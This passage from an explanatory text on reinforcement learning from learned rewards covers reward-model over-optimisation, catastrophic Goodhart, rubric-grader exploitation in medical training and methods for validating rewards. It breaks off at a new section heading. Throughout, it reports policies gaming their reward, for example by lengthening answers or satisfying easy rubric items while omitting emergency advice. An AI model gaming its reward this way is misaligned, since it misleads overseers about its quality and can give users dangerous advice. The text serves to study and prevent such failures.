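Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so they tolerated more optimisation. More labels also generally helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold reward, but training for one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

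Ordinary noise cannot explain the decline. If the proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of every gain in score would be a gain in gold reward. With a noise variance one third as large as the gold reward's, that share would be three quarters. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, the proxy might learn to reward length, and the policy might then keep lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping.

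"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, in reinforcement learning, the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy was about the same with or without a KL penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The paper cautions that this finding may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so engineers can't apply a safe KL limit for one method to the other.

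The main limitation is that the gold reward is also a model. The experiment shows the proxy failing to predict the gold model's labels on new answers, but it doesn't measure how those labels differ from what people wanted. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that a human judge would notice.

### Whether more labels postpone the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models. Their gold reward came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n selection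 reached.

The peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The exact formula is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but the returns from more comparisons clearly diminish. The pattern persisted when added noise reversed about a third of the labels.

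Their theoretical model gives a reason. It treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by either the distance the policy may move or the information in the labels, whichever is smaller. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7. Moving the policy beyond a KL of 8.7 then cannot raise the limit, though it can still expose the policy to the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

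The model assumes that a label on one answer reveals nothing about other answers. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, so the actual limit could be higher. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test what happens when reinforcement learning produces new kinds of answer.

### When a small KL is no protection

All of these results treat KL as a rough measure of risk. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this measure can fail completely if the reward model's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extremely large errors are not very rare.

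Suppose a policy copies the reference almost always, but with probability 10/t gives an answer that the reward model overrates by t or more. This raises the average learned reward by about 10, whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how likely such answers were under the reference. The table compares a heavy tail, where that probability is t⁻³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ:

| Size of the error, t | How often the policy makes use of it | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
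|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points of learned reward while its KL divergence barely increases, and the same method works for 100 points or 1,000. But almost all of its answers are the same as before, so their true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. They call it "catastrophic" because all the benefit of training is lost, and the policy ends up no better than the one it started from.

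If the errors instead have light tails and are independent of true quality, true quality rises as the KL penalty shrinks, without limit if quality has no upper limit. But errors usually depend on what the answer contains, such as its length or flattery, and Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice.

The researchers looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. For one of the models, the scores of random text did not clearly show whether the tails were heavy or light. The researchers also searched for text with an extremely high score. The best text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.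 This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. It is weaker evidence for other reward models, especially as the researchers measured the scores and not the errors.

Even with heavy tails, reinforcement learning might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL. Limiting the reward to a fixed range also prevents this failure, because it rules out extreme values. Over-optimisation can still occur, as it does in the worked example, where no score is above 1.

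### Over-optimisation of rubric rewards

A rubric reward might resist over-optimisation, because it is usually bounded and each criterion is easier to check than overall quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study at the data company Scale AI, tested this by training a language model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. During training, a grader model graded its answers against a rubric for each question. Afterwards, three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between the two sets of grades must come from the graders.

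The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers written before training, the weak grader agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 82.9% of criteria, and the strong grader did so on 92.1%. The researchers then took the criteria that the training grader had started to accept since the last check and measured what share of them, weighted by importance, all three stronger models rejected. This share is the *exploitation rate*.

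| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The nine-point difference in agreement before training did little to predict how differently the two graders would perform once a policy trained on their scores. Even with the strong grader, at least 15% of the medical criteria newly accepted during training were accepted wrongly, although it had wrongly accepted only 4.8% of all medical criteria before training. These percentages have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the error grew, but it does show that average accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of the gains.

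Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The medical policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended, with a score of 0.316.

The graders often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for a claim the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in similar proportions for both.

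Correct grading would not be enough either, because a rubric can omit something important. With the strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges who assessed overall quality without them preferred the model from before training. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges were language models, though, and the three stronger graders agreed with human experts only about as well as experts agree with each other, so the result is better evidence that the two standards conflict than that either one is right.

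A rubric can also create a loophole through the way it combines criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that, in a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. Suppose a rubric for the chest-pain question gives 10 points for advising emergency care and 2 points for each of ten easier items. An answer that meets all the easier items but omits the emergency advice earns 20 of 30 points. An answer that gives the advice and meets three easier items earns 16. Training would favour the dangerous answer even if the grader made no mistakes.

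Other studies describe the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards rose and then fell outside the training distribution, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as the true reward plus bias and random noise. Random noise doesn't push training in any consistent direction, but a bias towards long answers consistently rewards making them longer.

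### How rare the worst case is

Engineers can reply that serious over-optimisation is rare in practice. Reward models are getting better, each training step changes the policy only slightly, and someone can stop the run before quality falls.

There is strong evidence that better reward models help. Larger proxies postponed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger grader avoided most of the false progress in Mahmoud and colleagues', and NVIDIA's largest reward model produced the best policy. It is less clear whether more capable policies need better reward models. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, and Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar exploitation at 7, 14 and 32 billion. But NVIDIA reported that its policies exploited the reward model more as they became more capable. These findings could both be right,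 because the first two studies varied only the policy's size and kept the training method fixed, while NVIDIA's policies also improved in other ways.

Keeping each update small protects less well than limiting the total distance the policy moves, because small steps in the same direction add up. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Limiting the total distance helps, as the worked example shows at β = 0.2, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

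Early stopping works only if the engineers have some measure other than the learned reward. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training grader's score was highest at or near the end, so it never indicated that training should stop. The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They have the policy write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. This difference had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger graders' scores, and its best point was always within 100 training steps of theirs. An engineer could have used it to stop the runs with the weak grader at about the right time. But it compares the policy with the policy's own rubric-guided answers, so it is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

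The reply is therefore largely convincing about average quality, given a good reward model and a modest amount of training. It is less convincing about rare, serious errors, because an average can hide them in the trained policy as well as in the reward model. At β = 0.2, the average true reward in the worked example falls by only about 1%, but the policy now gives the bad answer about 12,000 times in a million conversations, compared with 1,000 before training. A test of 100 answers would contain only about one. Few people would object if that answer were merely clumsy, but if it tells a man with a heart attack to rest until tomorrow, training has made the chatbot give dangerous advice twelve times as often.

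## How a learned reward is validated

A reward model with a tiny average error can still lead a policy trained on it to give dangerous advice, so developers need more than one kind of test. The easiest is to compare the model's scores with held-out expert labels, but this shows only that the model predicts expert labels on data like its training data. Public benchmarks include harder cases and let developers compare the model with other reward models. When researchers know the true reward, they can calculate how far the learned one is from it. The test closest to real use is to train a new policy on the learned reward and judge how well that policy behaves.

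### Agreement with held-out labels

When the expert labels are comparisons, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the expert preferred. For numerical labels, researchers often use a *rank correlation*, which measures how closely the order of the model's scores matches that of the experts' scores. Spearman's version converts both sets of scores to ranks and computes the ordinary correlation between the ranks.

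A rank correlation can mislead if it pools different prompts. Suppose experts score two answers to an easy question at 0.8 and 0.9, and two answers to a hard question at 0.1 and 0.2. A reward model scores the same four answers at 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Spearman's correlation is 0.6, which looks fairly good, but the model ranks the answers to each question in the wrong order. Training usually compares answers to the same prompt, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer the worse answer to each question. Computing the correlation within each prompt would reveal the problem.

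Developers can also measure accuracy separately for low-scoring and high-scoring answers. McKinney and colleagues cite a study by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, in which a reward model became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred as its scores for both rose. Average accuracy over all pairs hides this decline, which matters because training makes high-scoring answers more common.

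Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is. The *expected calibration error*, which LeVine and colleagues used for translated summaries, groups comparisons with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose a reward model is 60% confident on 600 comparisons and right on 60% of them, and 95% confident on another 400 but right on only 80%. The error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

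Calibration affects how far training on the scores moves a policy. If two answers differ by 2 in score, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% probability that the higher-scored answer is preferred. If the model is right on only 73% of such pairs, the difference should have been 1. If every difference is twice as large as it should be, halving all the scores corrects the calibration without changing the accuracy. Leaving the scores uncorrected has the same effect on the KL-penalised solution as halving the penalty coefficient β, so the policy moves further from its reference than the labels justify.

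Even a calibration error of zero is weak evidence of a good reward, because overconfidence on some comparisons can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each comparison in a group, and half of the comparisons are about medicine. If it is right on 60% of the medical comparisons and all of the others, its accuracy on the group is 80% and the measured error is zero, even though it is badly overconfident about medicine.

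### Comparing a grader with physicians

A reward model that agrees with experts 75% of the time may be performing poorly or close to as well as possible, depending on how often the experts agree with one another. Researchers therefore often compare the two rates of agreement.

In HealthBench, a language model grades answers by applying rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI checked this grader in 2025 by having physicians make the same decisions. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the resulting dataset has 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 combinations of conversation, answer and criterion, with two physicians usually judging each one.

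About 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would be right about 77% of the time. To keep such a grader from scoring well, OpenAI used *macro F1*, the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that the physicians also gave, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. A grader that always answered "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be about 0.44.

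OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that it could replace a typical physician in applying these criteria, but weaker evidence that its verdicts are right, because the comparison is only as reliable as the physicians are consistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Clearer test cases might therefore raise agreement among physicians, and a grader that matches them now might then fall short.

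Disagreement can also concentrate where mistakes are most serious. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared 82,500 rubric decisions with decisions by two groups of physicians. The difficult cases were often plausible answers that did not explicitly state emergency thresholds, drug restrictions or follow-up plans. An average over all criteria gives these items no extra weight.

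Newer graders appear to agree with physicians more closely than physicians agree with each other. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for Japan. Two physicians independently judged whether an answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. Nine versions of current graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the settled labels on a balanced form of F1, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

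The graders had an easier target than the physicians, so these results don't mean that all nine were better than a physician. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items before anyone settled their disagreements. If they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would match the correct verdict about 86% of the time. By this rough calculation, the best grader was about as good as one physician. A fairer test would score both the graders and a new physician against the settled labels.

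Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, was the best grader when it answered without reasoning, ahead of the strongest general model. Allowing it to reason lowered its score. GPT-6.1 Sol came last. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers twice against identical criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. With about 13 criteria per conversation, regrading an answer would change about one verdict on average.

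### What agreement with experts misses

A grader can judge most criteria correctly and still give an inaccurate total score. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.76 for its grader on individual criteria, but the grader's total scores correlated with physicians' scores at only 0.54. A language model judging without a rubric did worse, at 0.26. The reported significance levels imply a sample of only about 50 answers, so both correlations are uncertain.

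The rubric can also be wrong, in which case even a grader that applies it perfectly will produce a bad reward. Hisada and colleagues found that over a third of the problems they corrected were already present in the original HealthBench rubrics. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice.

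Their chest-pain example shows that checking only whether rubrics rank models sensibly can miss such an error. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. After translation into Japanese, none of 54 answers from 18 models met this criterion. When the researchers changed the numbers to Japan's, 48 did. One answer that told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the corrected one. But across the whole benchmark, the ranking of the 18 models barely changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.817.

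In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores fall when an answer gets worse. They inserted one clinically relevant error into each answer written by a language model, then scored the original and altered versions with the same grader and rubric. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and advice to wait when the patient needed care. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

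Ties were the most common result on HealthBench. The share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties, was 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. This means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The rubrics did little better than chance on HealthBench Professional, which averages 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 on HealthBench.

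The rubrics worked best when a criterion named the fact altered by the error. Farrow and colleagues confirmed this on another dataset by removing the criteria that checked specific facts. Discrimination on the hardest errors fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. On the medical benchmarks, wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors detected least often, although reviewers strongly agreed that they mattered. A rubric's writer can require an answer to recommend the right drug but can't list every wrong dose a model might give.

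Another method checked each claim against search results. On 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, it flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those claims may have been wrong. Until someone finds out how many were, subtracting these flags from a reward would be risky.

These errors were artificial, and real ones may be easier or harder to detect. But the experiment can reveal gaps in the criteria that agreement statistics miss. If no criterion mentions the dose, physicians and the grader can agree on every verdict even though the reward doesn't penalize the policy for a dangerous dose.

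### Reward model benchmarks

A benchmark lets developers compare reward models on the same prompts and answers. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each prompt with one answer that should win and one that should lose. It became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after policy training.

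*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% were previously unreleased messages that people had written to chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from tests of finished policies, so a reward model could do well on both the benchmark and those tests because they shared prompts.

In five of the six domains, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is harder than a test with one bad answer, because a model that beats each bad answer 90% of the time would beat all three only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without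 strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

The best model in Malik and colleagues' comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1:

| Domain | What makes an answer good | How the team checked the answers | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program | 66.3 |
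| Mathematics | It reaches the correct result | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 |
| Safety | It refuses or complies appropriately | Rubrics and a check by hand | 96.7 |
| Focus | It answers the question asked | The team had a model write off-topic answers as the bad ones | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is one of several correct answers | By hand | 81.2 |

These scores are for models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The average also hides large differences between categories. The same model almost always recognised an off-topic answer but missed about a third of the broken constraints. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower average, 79.5, but scored 89.8 in mathematics. For a developer who wants to train a policy on mathematics, the mathematics score is more useful than the overall ranking.

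The benchmark's labels come from programs, language models and the team's own checks, so it doesn't test whether a reward model agrees with specialists. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model can predict a physician's judgement of medical advice.

### From benchmark accuracy to a trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark predicts two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-n selection, in which 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers written by the same language model. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the models' choices, averaged over seven tests. The scores varied widely, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain, so the result is less informative about how to choose between two good models.

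The reinforcement learning experiments used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A comparable model trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. Most of the reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies that did about as well as that model. A very low benchmark score was therefore a sign that a reward model might produce a poor policy, but above a moderate score, higher scores made little difference to the policy.

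Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced worse policies when the reward model and the policy started from different versions of a language model, even versions of the same original. Policies were also worse when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts than the policy used. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model, rather than use the finished reward model as it is.

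The two uses probably differ because reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can then produce outputs unlike those the benchmark used to test the reward models.

Another reason accuracy may not predict the result of training is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. *What makes a reward model a good teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, a policy can improve very slowly if the scores vary little across its answers.

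Suppose a policy gives three answers with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. Model A scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so it orders every pair correctly. Model B scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, which reverses the middle and worst answers. One small training step raises the average true reward 40 times as much with B as with A. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy has an average true reward of almost 1 for B but only 0.53 for A, because the gaps between A's scores are small relative to the penalty.

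Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but no single multiplier works for a model whose scores vary widely on some prompts and hardly at all on others. The spread also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's. Before training, developers can measure the spread with little compute by sampling several answers to each prompt from the policy they intend to train and calculating the variance of their scores.

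More accurate labels may not lead to a better policy either. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated walker to stand, walk and run. Some reward models learned from the majority preference of 50 people on each pair of clips, and others from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward. The researchers judged all the policies by that same hand-written reward, so the program's labels were perfect by that standard.

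Yet after the first round of labels, when people and the program had judged the same clips, people's labels produced better policies on all three tasks. For walking, the policy trained with people's labels earned 87% of the return of one trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 69% for the program's labels. Later in training the order reversed, and for standing, people's labels reached 61% and the program's 96%. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to compare clips when both are close to the target. They also found that training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the policies. A label's value therefore depends on which behaviour it covers and when the policy needs it, as well as on whether it is correct.

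### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward, they can compare it directly with the learned one. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because rescaling, added constants and potential shaping can change every reward value without changing the best policy.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying differences in reward functions*, proposed a distance that ignores these changes, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Researchers calculate it as follows:

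1. Choose a set of transitions on which to compare the rewards, called the *coverage distribution*. A transition consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′.
2. Convert each reward R to a standard form that potential shaping doesn't change:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn at random from chosen distributions.
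3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over the coverage distribution.
4. Convert the correlation to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The result is 0 if the standardised rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Step 3 removes differences in scale and added constants, because they do not affect a correlation.

Suppose a block can be on the table, in the gripper or on the stack. The true reward is 1 for any transition that ends on the stack and 0 otherwise. Learned reward A doubles the true reward and adds potential shaping, with a potential of 3 while the gripper holds the block and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 1, let all nine transitions count equally, and ignore the action. Step 2 then takes each transition's reward, adds the average reward for transitions that start from its next state, and subtracts both the average for transitions that start from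 its current state and the overall average.

Each cell lists the reward for ending on the table, in the gripper and on the stack:

| Block starts | True reward | Reward A | A in standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the table | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 2 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |
| In the gripper | 0, 0, 1 | −3, 0, −1 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |
| On the stack | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 2 | −2/3, −2/3, 4/3 |

For example, moving the block from the table to the gripper earns 3 under A. The average reward is −4/3 from the gripper, 5/3 from the table, and 2/3 overall. The standardised reward is therefore 3 − 4/3 − 5/3 − 2/3 = −2/3. The standardised true reward is −1/3, −1/3, 2/3 in every row, which is half of A's, so the correlation is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0.

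Learned reward B gives 1 whenever the block ends in the gripper or on the stack. Its standardised correlation with the true reward is 0.5, so its distance from the true reward is also 0.5. If the researchers had skipped step 2, A's distance would have been 0.66, and B would have looked closer to the true reward than A. But B is the dangerous one, because an arm that holds the block forever gets as much reward as one that stacks it.

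Step 2 of EPIC pairs states at random, so it can include transitions that never occur, such as a block jumping from the table to the stack. A neural network's scores for these transitions may be meaningless. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) reduces this problem by using a model of the environment to keep the comparison closer to transitions that can happen.

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances between rewards. It has a stronger guarantee, because the distances provably bound worst-case regret from both above and below. STARC takes the environment's dynamics as given and treats two rewards as equal if they rank all policies in the same order. This is useful for a fixed environment but can hide a problem in a new one. For example, if half of all pushes topple the block, the distance can be zero between a reward for upright blocks and a reward for toppled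 ones, even though the two lead to different behaviour on a slippery table.

An average over transitions can also understate a serious error. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out that a reward may lead to a very poor policy even when correcting it on a few transitions would make the best policy optimal again. If those transitions are rare in the coverage distribution, they hardly affect EPIC.

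The main limitation of all three distances is that they can test correctness only against a known reward. Researchers can measure the distance between two learned rewards, but a small distance shows only that the two agree, and networks trained on the same labels may have learned the same mistake. These distances are therefore most useful for developing methods in simulation.

### Training a new policy on a frozen reward

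A *relearning test* measures the consequence that matters most. Researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and score that policy by the intended reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a matching definition of a bad reward. If J is the return under the true reward, a learned reward is misspecified when

J(best policy for the learned reward) < J(best policy for the true reward)

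A relearning test estimates the left-hand side with a policy that real training can produce.

The test is necessary because many researchers evaluate only the policy that was trained alongside the reward model. The reward model received new labels whenever that policy's behaviour changed, so it only had to be roughly right about the policy's current behaviour. A new policy starts with different behaviour, and there are no new labels to correct the reward model's errors.

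In an early example, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues froze reward models that had successfully trained game-playing agents and used them to train new agents. In some games, the new agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. The agent was getting better at earning the learned reward, so the reward was at fault. McKinney and colleagues note that the experiment took up only about half a page of the paper and did not examine what makes such failures more likely.

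McKinney and colleagues studied this in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running fast without using too much force. In every run, a program supplied 2,000 comparisons of short clips. They varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of labels, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each, for a total of 50 relearning runs.

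The new agents tended to do worse when the original agent had done better. With more training, the original agent ran well sooner, so most of the labelled clips showed good running and few showed the transition from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model became accurate for skilled behaviour but gave poor guidance to an agent just starting to learn. They did not test this explanation separately, and the 50 runs used only ten independent rewards, but the trend indicates that an agent can succeed without a good reward.

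Another test used a small gridworld with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent should stay in the inner room. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the labels hardly constrained the reward there. Some individual reward networks gave very high scores to places in the outer room. New agents trained on individual networks had inconsistent results, and many earned almost nothing.

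Averaging five networks removed the failures, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. The individual networks' false high scores were in different places, so averaging lowered them. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all five networks share. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so testing only those agents would not have shown the benefit.

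In another small gridworld, the relearning test and EPIC gave conflicting results. After about 400,000 training steps, the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward grew, but new agents trained on the learned rewards still did well. The larger distance didn't matter in that gridworld, but it might if the rewards were used in a different environment.

A failed relearning test doesn't always mean that the reward is wrong, because reinforcement learning can fail even with a perfect reward. To tell whether the algorithm is at fault, researchers can use it to train another policy on the true reward. They can also compare how the learned reward scores the old and new policies. If the new policy scores higher but behaves worse, training has exploited an error in the learned reward. If it scores lower and behaves worse, training has failed to optimise the learned reward. Saliency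 maps and counterfactual inputs can then help identify which feature caused an error.

Language model policies are already routinely trained on frozen reward models, so Malik and colleagues' 17 PPO runs were effectively relearning tests. Judging the new policy is the expensive part. Outside simulations, experts have to label its behaviour because the learned reward can't be used to validate itself.

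Passing the test once also leaves other policies untested. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, cited by McKinney and colleagues, more capable agents sometimes earned less true reward because they were better at exploiting flaws in hand-written rewards. A reward that works with a weak algorithm may therefore fail with a stronger one. Repeating the test with several algorithms and starting policies gives better evidence, and deliberately searching for behaviour the reward overrates can find errors that ordinary training misses.

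### When a good policy proves little

A policy can also succeed with a bad reward. Michaud and colleagues trained gridworld agents on a reward for missing goals, and these agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy can learn what to do from the recordings, even when the reward is bad.

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that offline training on many standard datasets produced good policies even when the reward was zero everywhere or the negative of the true reward. Offline algorithms usually discourage actions that are absent from the data. If the data show mostly good behaviour, staying close to them is enough to do well.

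The KL-penalised solution shows a simple version of this effect when every answer or action has the same reward. The exponential factor is then the same for all of them and cancels, so the best policy is the reference policy. If the reference imitates recordings that succeed 80% of the time, the trained policy will also succeed about 80% of the time. A developer who saw only that success rate might attribute it to the reward model, even though the reward model contributed nothing.

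Training two comparison policies on the same recordings, one with a constant reward and one with the learned scores shuffled at random, tests whether the learned reward contributed to a policy's success. If the policy trained on the original scores does no better than these, its success is no evidence that the reward is right. Comparing it with an imitation policy, as Konyushkova and colleagues did, serves a similar purpose. Success is also stronger evidence when the recordings are poor. Much of Cabi and colleagues' archive consisted of random movements, and copying those would rarely stack a block.

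Even a clear advantage over the controls shows only that the reward contains useful information for that dataset. The reward might still fail when a policy can explore freely, because the offline algorithm kept its policy away from behaviour the reward overrates.

| Test | What it needs | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or rank correlation on held-out labels | Expert labels kept out of training | Poor prediction of the experts on familiar data | Mistakes the experts share, and rare behaviour that the model overrates |
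| Expected calibration error | Held-out labels and the model's confidence | Scores that are too far apart or too close together | Errors that cancel within a confidence group |
| Comparison with agreement between experts | Several experts for each item | A grader that matches experts less well than they match each other | Faults in the rubric and facts it leaves out |
| Inserted errors | Pairs of answers that differ by one known error | Serious mistakes that don't lower the score | Kinds of error that nobody inserted |
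| Benchmark | A shared set of prompts and checked answers | Weaknesses in particular domains | Whether the model suits a given policy and its prompts |
| EPIC, DARD or STARC | A known reward, and for DARD and STARC the environment's dynamics | Differences that remain after removing scale and shaping | Errors on a few transitions that decide what the policy does |
| Relearning test | A full training run and a trusted way to judge the result | Rewards that mislead a new policy | Errors that another algorithm or environment would expose |
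| Constant or shuffled reward | Extra training runs on the same recordings | Success that comes from the data and not the reward | Errors outside the behaviour in the recordings |

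## Keeping a learned reward reliable

A learned reward is least reliable on behaviour that the labels don't cover, and training a policy tends to produce such behaviour. Developers can lower the reward for that behaviour, refit the reward model on the labels they already have, or ask experts for new labels. For some tasks, they can replace the reward model with a program that checks the result.

### Lowering the reward where models disagree

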